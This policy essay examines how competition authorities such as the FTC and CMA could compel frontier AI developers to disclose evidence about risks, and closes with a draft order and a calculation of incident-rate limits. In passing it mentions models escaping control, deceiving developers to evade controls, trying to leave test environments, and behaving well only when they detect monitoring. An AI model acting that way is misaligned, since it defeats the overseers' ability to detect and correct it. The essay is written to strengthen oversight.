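Competition authorities designed their confidentiality protections mainly for prices, costs and contracts. Publishing averages or removing names can hide what one company charges, but a working attack on a model is just as effective without the developer's name, and it may work on several companies' models.

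Commercial secrets and dangerous technical information also stay sensitive for different lengths of time. EU courts generally presume that commercial information is no longer secret after five years, because a five-year-old price list is of little use to a rival. A software weakness may become harmless within days if the company fixes it, while instructions for making a pathogen could stay dangerous for decades. An authority would have to judge each case separately, probably with help from security specialists and biologists, whom competition authorities don't normally employ.

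A company's consent isn't a reliable guide to what should be published. A business can usually agree to the release of its own trade secrets because it will bear most of the loss, but if a developer agreed to publish details of a dangerous capability, other people would bear the risk. The opposite problem is more likely. A developer embarrassed by a test result could call it too dangerous to publish, and outsiders could not tell whether the danger was real. Someone independent of the company who can see its full answer would have to decide what to publish.

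The reasoning in the line-of-business case also fits hazardous information badly. The judges could postpone the question of confidentiality because the companies feared publication, which the FTC controlled. Hazardous information can cause harm as soon as it leaves the company, if a hacker or a careless official gets hold of it. An authority that collected the worst safety failures of every frontier developer in one place would be an obvious target for foreign intelligence services.

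Some existing protections could help. Governments can classify information whose disclosure would threaten national security, but few people at a competition authority may then be able to read it. A 2002 US law protects information about weaknesses in critical infrastructure from public disclosure and limits its use in civil lawsuits, but it covers only what companies volunteer, not their answers to a compulsory order. The data room that the Commission set up for Meta's private documents is a more promising approach. Officials could read the most dangerous records on a developer's premises and take away only their conclusions, much as evaluators can test an AI model without removing a copy.

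In most cases, an authority could also avoid asking for the dangerous details. To judge how well safeguards work, it needs the number of failures, their severity and how long the company took to fix them, but not the text that caused each failure. If officials doubt a company's figures, they have to look at the raw records, and because these contain the most dangerous details, a sensible authority would check a small sample.

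Secrecy can also cause harm. If one developer discovers an attack that also works on its rivals' models, the rivals need to know quickly. A competition authority's rules and habits discourage it from telling them, because it tries to keep one company's secrets from reaching another. A law on AI inquiries would have to expressly allow the authority to send such warnings, and to do so without naming the company that found the problem.

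### Presidential control of the FTC

In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. By law, a president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump alleged none of these. He told the commissioners that keeping them on was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts.

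In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the law restricting the president's power to remove Federal Trade Commission (FTC) commissioners was unconstitutional. The vote was 6–3, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), and the decision overruled a 1935 case that had protected commissioners from removal without cause. The majority left open whether the same reasoning applies to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. But a new AI regulator with powers like the FTC's to investigate companies, make binding rules and sue to enforce the law would almost certainly come under the president's control too.

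Chief Justice Roberts defended the result by arguing that officials who use the president's power answer to the president, who answers to the voters. He also doubted that independent agencies are really independent, because officials the president can't control may become more obedient to Congress. On this view, people should trust an inquiry more when they know who is responsible for it. If the FTC buried a report on AI risk, for example, voters could blame the president.

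But voters can blame a president only for a report they know about, and most would never hear of an inquiry that the FTC decided not to open. In her dissent, Justice Sotomayor wrote that the ruling leaves a president with "far greater power than ever before", according to FedManager's *Supreme Court Narrows 90-Year-Old Limits on Presidential Removal Power*. The ABA Journal describes the dismissals as part of a broader campaign to replace perceived liberals at independent agencies with loyalists. On this view, readers have less reason to trust an inquiry, because the president could dismiss anyone who insisted on publishing an unwelcome finding.

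The loss of internal disagreement may matter most for an inquiry. When Ferguson published his dissent from the AI partnerships report in January 2025, he was in the minority, and the law protected him from dismissal for disagreeing. A commissioner who wanted to criticize the FTC as too lenient with an AI company now has no such protection. With both Democrats gone, the public is also less likely to find out, through a dissent, that staff left something out.

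Legal independence was never a complete safeguard, though. The 1935 precedent was still in force when the FTC sent its demand to Media Matters, although Trump had already fired the two Democrats. The courts stopped that demand, but they can do much less about an inquiry that an agency never starts or a report that it quietly weakens before publication.

Readers of an FTC report on frontier AI will therefore have to consider who benefits from its findings. If an administration friendly to AI companies publishes evidence that the companies ignored warnings, readers can take it seriously. They will have more doubts if the report clears a company close to the president or condemns one the president has attacked. Those doubts may be unfair to the staff who wrote the report, and quoting the companies' own documents would help reduce them by letting readers judge some of the evidence for themselves.

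### The change of chair at the CMA

The British government changed the CMA's leadership in January 2025. Ministers wanted regulators to do more for economic growth, and the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, stepped down after his plans failed to satisfy them. They appointed Doug Gurr, who had run Amazon's British business, as interim chair. In May the government published a "strategic steer" saying it expected the CMA to support growth and investment.

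The case for this is much like Roberts's. Voters had elected a government that promised growth, and a chair who doesn't share its priorities can hinder them. Ministers did not take over the CMA's decisions in individual cases, and a steer is not binding. Parliament can also question ministers about their appointments.

Critics could answer that the government had not accused Bokkerink of any misconduct, and that the CMA was investigating Amazon's cloud business when Gurr arrived. A chair can step aside from cases that involve a former employer, but everyone else at the authority has seen why the last chair left. An official choosing the next market to investigate might avoid one in which ministers were hoping for investment, even if nobody told them to.

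Later events in the cloud case offer some support to each side. The independent group criticised both Amazon and Microsoft in its provisional findings a week after Gurr's appointment, but the CMA's board later declined to follow the group's recommendation. There is no public evidence that Gurr's background affected the board's decision, but his appointment made it easier to suspect that it had. The government plans to give final decisions on markets to committees that include board members, which would remove the independent groups, the part of the system best protected from such suspicions.

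## Arguments for and against a frontier AI inquiry power, with a draft order

The case for giving an AI authority an inquiry power depends on five claims: developers hold important evidence about risk, a legal demand would get it, officials could understand it, it would arrive in time, and someone would make a different decision because of it. If any of these is false, the authority could collect thousands of documents without making anyone safer.

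### Whether developers have the evidence

In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a chatbot that was sometimes aggressive and even threatened users. Microsoft dealt with the problems but never published a report on their causes, according to Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. By 2026 the complaints concerned more serious events. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a campaign group, and other organisations told Senate leaders that developers had not been "fully transparent" about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models.

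Developers may not have the decisive facts either. Casper and colleagues quote two Princeton researchers, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that estimating the probability of a disaster from artificial general intelligence isn't meaningful, because nobody has past data to calibrate the prediction. If they are right, officials could read all of every AI company's documents and still not know how likely such a disaster is.

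But a government can make many decisions without that number. If it is deciding whether to require better protection against the theft of AI models, for example, it would help to know how often people have tried to steal them and how far they got. The companies' security teams have records of the attempts they noticed, and outsiders mostly don't.

### Whether a legal demand would get it

Companies could respond to an inquiry power by writing less down. Casper and colleagues quote an article on the legal website FindLaw warning that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a possible design flaw may later implicate the company "when a lawsuit arises". An AI developer's lawyers, expecting a demand for every document about safeguard failures, might tell staff to discuss them only in person.

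Casper and colleagues would deal with this by making companies keep records. They propose 15 measures for producing evidence, including reports on internal risk assessments, security, computing power and how people use a model after its release. Courts could compare a developer's records with those of its peers, so a company with suspiciously few records would need to explain why. This is a good argument for combining an inquiry power with a record-keeping duty, because without the duty, the companies that documented their problems most carefully would have the most to fear from an inquiry.

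It is also hard to run an AI company without written records, because engineers need logs to find out why a model misbehaved. And people don't always follow their lawyers' advice. The cloud companies in the FTC's partnerships study were large and had good legal advice, but the FTC still found candid remarks in their internal documents.

A legal demand works less well against a developer in another country. An American or European authority would struggle to compel answers from the Chinese companies that make the best open models. Anyone can download and test those models once released, which makes up for some of the missing information, but testing them reveals little about what the companies have yet to release.

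### Whether officials could understand it

Lawyers and economists who can read a cloud contract would have much more trouble with the raw results of a test for deceptive behaviour, and a legislature can easily create a power without funding the staff to use it. According to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an earlier draft of one American bill would have authorised $100 million a year for three years and let the government pay technical experts above the normal scale. The next version put a new official in charge of nearly everything but left out both provisions. The post also reports that the government's existing AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had just lost two prominent staff members.

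An authority can learn a lot by putting the same question to five companies and comparing their answers, even if it knows less about AI than they do. Suppose four report that their safeguards weaken in long conversations and the fifth does not. The fifth may have better safeguards, or it may never have tested for the problem, and a competent official without a computer science degree could ask which. AI models can also help the authority search large collections of documents, although it would be unwise to rely on a model made by one of the companies it was studying.

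Those methods help a small technical team do more but can't replace it. Someone still has to notice when a company answers a slightly easier question than the one it was asked. An inquiry power without a budget for such people would probably fail at this step, even if every company cooperated.

### Whether it would arrive in time

Many market inquiries have taken longer than AI developers now take to produce a new generation of models. An authority can avoid some of this delay by asking fewer questions and publishing findings before the inquiry ends, but it would still have to wait for a legislature to create any new power. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), even the strongest current American proposal would not bring most of its measures into force for 18 months. The FTC could use its existing power to demand written reports as early as next week, which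 is a large advantage over a new power.

### Whether anyone would decide differently

Governments sometimes call for more evidence so that they don't have to act. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco "unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues describe how tobacco and fossil fuel companies used such arguments for years to delay regulation. An inquiry into frontier AI could also be used to delay action. A minister under pressure after an incident could announce a study, and the public might have moved on by the time it came out. The groups that wrote to the Senate raised a related concern when they argued that transparency would keep falling short without binding safety standards.

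A legislature could reduce this risk by deciding in advance what should happen after certain findings. If any developer reported the theft of a frontier model, for example, the law could require the government to decide within 30 days whether to impose security rules, and to publish its reasons. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, and 16 co-authors proposed something similar in 2024, a blueprint matching policy responses to different conditions in society. Casper and colleagues fairly called the proposal "unworkably vague", but a short list of findings and deadlines would make it specific.

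Inquiries can also change what companies do. The share of suspect settlements between drug companies fell sharply once European officials started reading them every year. An AI developer might think harder before rejecting a safeguard if it knows it will have to explain why.

### The case for waiting

Some critics would oppose early intervention even if all five claims were true. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that backs AI companies, argued in 2024 that governments should depart from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". He has an interest in the outcome, but his test is reasonable. People were breaking into computers long before AI models could help them, so a government should want to know how much worse the models make the problem.

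Bommasani and his co-authors took a more moderate position in 2024, writing that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard". In a 2025 *Science* article, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani and 19 co-authors argued that policy should speed up the production of evidence as well as draw on it. The co-authors included Narayanan, who doubts that anyone can estimate the probability of an AI disaster.

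Casper and colleagues answer the case for waiting by distinguishing two kinds of rules. Substantive rules limit what a company can do with an AI system, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company can sell. Process rules govern how the company works, like a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence.

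This answer works well against Casado. Measuring how much an unreleased model adds to the risk of hacking requires information from its developer, so a government that followed his advice but refused to collect that information could wait forever. The disagreement with Bommasani is much smaller and is mostly about how much evidence a government needs before it imposes substantive rules. An inquiry is far from "highly committal" compared with other regulation, because it doesn't stop a company from releasing anything.

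The remaining objection is the burden on companies. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes federal concern that overregulation would chill AI development. Casper and colleagues reply that documentation is much less burdensome than substantive rules, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to the most demanding practices on their list. They call the risk of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible".

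They are right about the money, at least for companies that spend billions on computing. But the people who can explain why a safeguard failed are often the people who have to fix it, and answering questions takes time away from that work. An authority should therefore ask few questions and choose them well. The FTC's chatbot order, with 23 questions in many parts, would be a poor model for a regular request.

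Companies may also fear that their answers will lead to stricter rules or lawsuits. Casper and colleagues reply that if this happened, it would be because the evidence had persuaded policymakers, as evidence is meant to do. That's true of good evidence, but a count of failures alone could mislead people. The developer that tests its safeguards most often will probably find the most failures, and a newspaper could easily make it look like the most dangerous company. An authority can prevent some of this by publishing the number of tests next to the number of failures.

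### Evidence about events that have not happened

The most important difference between competition inquiries and frontier AI oversight is that competition inquiries mostly reconstruct the past. Drug companies had signed their settlements before European officials read them, and Microsoft had already set its licence prices, so officials were looking for answers that existed. Some of the most important questions about frontier AI are about the future, and even an honest company may not know the answers. For example, it may not know whether its next model will be able to help someone start an epidemic, or whether the model will escape its control in a way that no earlier model has.

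A clean record is also less reassuring when the worst events are rare. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine flights before it was lost on its tenth launch in 1986. The earlier successes had encouraged engineers to neglect warnings. An authority's mistakes about frontier AI are also harder to correct. If it overlooks a cartel, it can fine the companies years later and their customers can sue for what they overpaid, but a fine would not undo an epidemic.

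When competition authorities review a merger, they forecast its effects before the deal closes by reading the companies' plans and looking at how earlier mergers in similar markets turned out. Reading plans would work for AI too, and the CMA can already demand forecasts from businesses in a market study. Comparing past cases would help much less, because there have been few, if any, AI catastrophes to learn from.

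Still, the Challenger disaster suggests what an inquiry could find. On several earlier shuttle flights, hot gas had damaged the seals in the booster rockets, and engineers had recorded the damage. An investigator who asked for every sign of unexpected damage would have learned about the seals, even though there had been no fatal accidents to report. A question about "harm" could miss similar warnings in frontier AI, such as a model that tried to leave its test environment and failed, or a safeguard that worked only because an engineer happened to be watching.

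An authority could also ask developers for dated predictions. A company might have to state what score it expects its next model to get on a standard test of hacking ability, and officials could compare the prediction with the actual score after training. After a few rounds, they would know whether the company usually predicts scores that are too low. If it does, the government should allow for that when deciding how early to require safeguards.

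Neither approach would reveal a danger that nobody thought to test for and that left no trace. Casper and colleagues warn that a policy based only on existing evidence will neglect whatever is difficult to measure, and an inquiry has the same weakness. An inquiry would make sense alongside security rules and independent testing, but it would be dangerous to rely on it instead of them.

### The Commerce Department's survey proposal

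The US government came close to collecting some of this information regularly. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have added AI to its existing surveys of American industry (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). Companies would have had to report every quarter if they developed models, or owned computing clusters, above a certain size.

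The threshold for a model was 10²⁶ computational operations in training, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), a law firm's summary. For a cluster it was 10²⁰ operations per second, with fast connections between the machines. Each report would have covered the company's current activities and its plans for the next six months. The department could also have required companies to answer further questions, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

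This combination was promising. Officials could have used the quarterly reports to compare companies over time, and the follow-up questions to investigate anything odd in a report without waiting for Congress to change the law. The six-month plans would have given them notice of some models before training began.

Computing power is a crude way to choose companies, since a smaller model can be more dangerous than a larger one. Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds for process rules, because wrongly including a company creates only some extra paperwork. Missing a company that should be covered is the more serious mistake. A threshold set in 2024 would need regular revision as developers learned to build more capable models with the same amount of computing power.

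The proposal depended heavily on Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, and on an older defence production law. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the department does not appear to have adopted the rule since. If Congress had written the survey into a statute, a new president could not have revoked its legal basis on taking office, though an unwilling administration could still have neglected it.

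### What the states require

California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's will give them 72 hours from 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

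*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management, makes them disclose it, and gives government bodies ways to check what they say. The idea came from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor had requested. Ziosi and colleagues think California still has to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

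According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025), unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident under SB 53 only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a thief copied a frontier model, the developer would therefore have no duty to report the theft under that part of the law until somebody was injured or killed. An authority with an inquiry power could ask about thefts without waiting for legislators to amend the definition.

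Standing duties have the advantage that an authority receives information without first having to suspect that it exists. An authority that could only send questions might not think to ask about a new kind of failure until months after the first case. Standing duties and an inquiry power would work best together, with the authority using incident reports to help decide what to ask in its next inquiry.

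### The federal bills

Members of Congress had three serious proposals by early December 2026. Hashim and colleagues report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act, led by Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive. Its July version had a much better definition of an incident than California's, though it borrowed other parts of that law. According to her office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the bill counts unauthorised access to a model's weights as an incident even if no one is injured. It also counts loss of control and cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, another LessWrong post, points out that three of the four triggers require no harm.

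But the U.S. House text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) excluded lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, as California's law does. The regulator might therefore never learn of some risks from military or intelligence uses. PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, reports that the July version would have given the regulator unredacted assessment reports and exempted them from public-records requests. Trahan has since revised the bill.

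Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. This would give the regulator the same kind of leverage as a merger review, though less over a model that a company meant to use only internally. Both this bill and the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organisations to examine models.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. The bill would include incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, one of its three sponsors. Hashim and colleagues report that CAISI could also make companies accept "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". To set sensible bounds, CAISI would first need good answers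 about companies' internal use of AI models, including how much of their research the models already do.

The table compares these proposals and laws by how the government would get its evidence.

| Measure | Main sources of evidence | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department survey | Quarterly reports, six-month plans and answers to follow-up questions | Apparently never adopted |
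| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks; incident reports within 15 days | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks; incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Safety frameworks and incident reports; annual independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Incident reports and a register of developers (July version); examination by independent organisations | Bill, since revised |
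| MONITOR Act | Examination by independent organisations; approval before release | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Incident reports; government evaluators inside companies | Discussion draft |

Another House bill, introduced in June, would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Capability reports are more relevant than incident reports to what a model could do next.

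If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, evaluators working inside a company could ask new questions every day, and a separate inquiry power would add less. Until then, an inquiry could supply facts that legislators need to choose between the three bills. For example, it could establish whether companies use their most capable models internally for months before releasing them. If they do, requiring approval before release would come too late to address many of the risks.

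### A short order to a handful of developers

A first order could go to five developers and cover the previous twelve months. It would apply to every model a company had trained or used, including unreleased ones. An "incident" would mean any occasion when a model gained access or took action beyond the limits its operators had set, whether or not anyone was harmed. A senior official at each company would swear to the answers.

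| Question | Deadline | Form of the answer | Check against a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased capabilities: Which of your unreleased models beat your best released model on your own tests of hacking, biology or AI research? What scores do you expect from your next model, and when? | 21 days | A table of scores and dates, with the test methods and raw results | Outside evaluators repeat two tests, which officials choose after receiving the answers |
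| Incidents: What incidents have you recorded? How many runs did you monitor, out of how many in total? | 14 days; 72 hours for each new incident | One line per incident, with the date, the model, how staff found out and how long it took to stop | Officials compare the list with accounts from affected organisations, whistleblowers and state incident reports |
| Internal use: What work do AI models do in your company without a person approving each step? Who can stop them? | 30 days | A list of tasks and permissions, with the job titles of the people responsible | Officials choose one week and compare the list with that week's access logs |
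| Safeguard failures: How often did you test each safeguard on your most capable model, and how often did it fail? Which known failures remain? | 30 days | Numbers of tests and failures, without the text that caused them | Officials read a random sample of raw records on the company's premises |
| Security: How many people can copy the weights of your most capable model? What attempts at theft have you detected? | 14 days | A confidential report, which officials read on the company's premises | Officials compare it with access logs and with reports from outside security testers |

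The FTC could probably send these questions as 6(b) orders, because they ask for written answers and go to fewer than ten companies. It would need the companies' agreement, or a new law, to have evaluators repeat a test, and it would need another way to get evidence from outsiders, such as voluntary interviews.

The shortest deadlines apply to facts that a well-run company should already have in one place. A developer's failure to list its own incidents within two weeks would itself be important information for officials. Questions about internal use and safeguards have longer deadlines because staff may have to combine records from several teams. Any company could ask for more time on one question without delaying its other answers.

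Officials choose the tests, the week and the sample only after the answers arrive, because a company that knew in advance which records they would read could prepare those carefully and neglect the rest. The checks would miss some false answers, but a company could not predict which ones.

Companies would also have to explain how they had looked for anything they reported as zero. Suppose a developer monitored 1,000 runs of a model and recorded no incidents. If the true rate of incidents per run is *p*, the probability of seeing none in 1,000 runs is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3%. If customers and staff run the model ten million times, a rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 incidents.

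The figure of 30,000 is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. The calculation doesn't measure how serious the incidents would be. It assumes that the runs are independent of one another and that the 1,000 monitored runs are representative of the ten million. A thousand near-identical runs of one simple task would not meet either assumption, nor would runs in which the model behaved well because it had detected the monitoring.

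The calculation also assumes that the monitoring catches every incident. If it catches only half, the upper limit doubles to about 60,000. With a million incident-free runs and perfect monitoring, the limit would fall to about 30. The order therefore includes questions about how many runs a company monitored as well as how many incidents it found.
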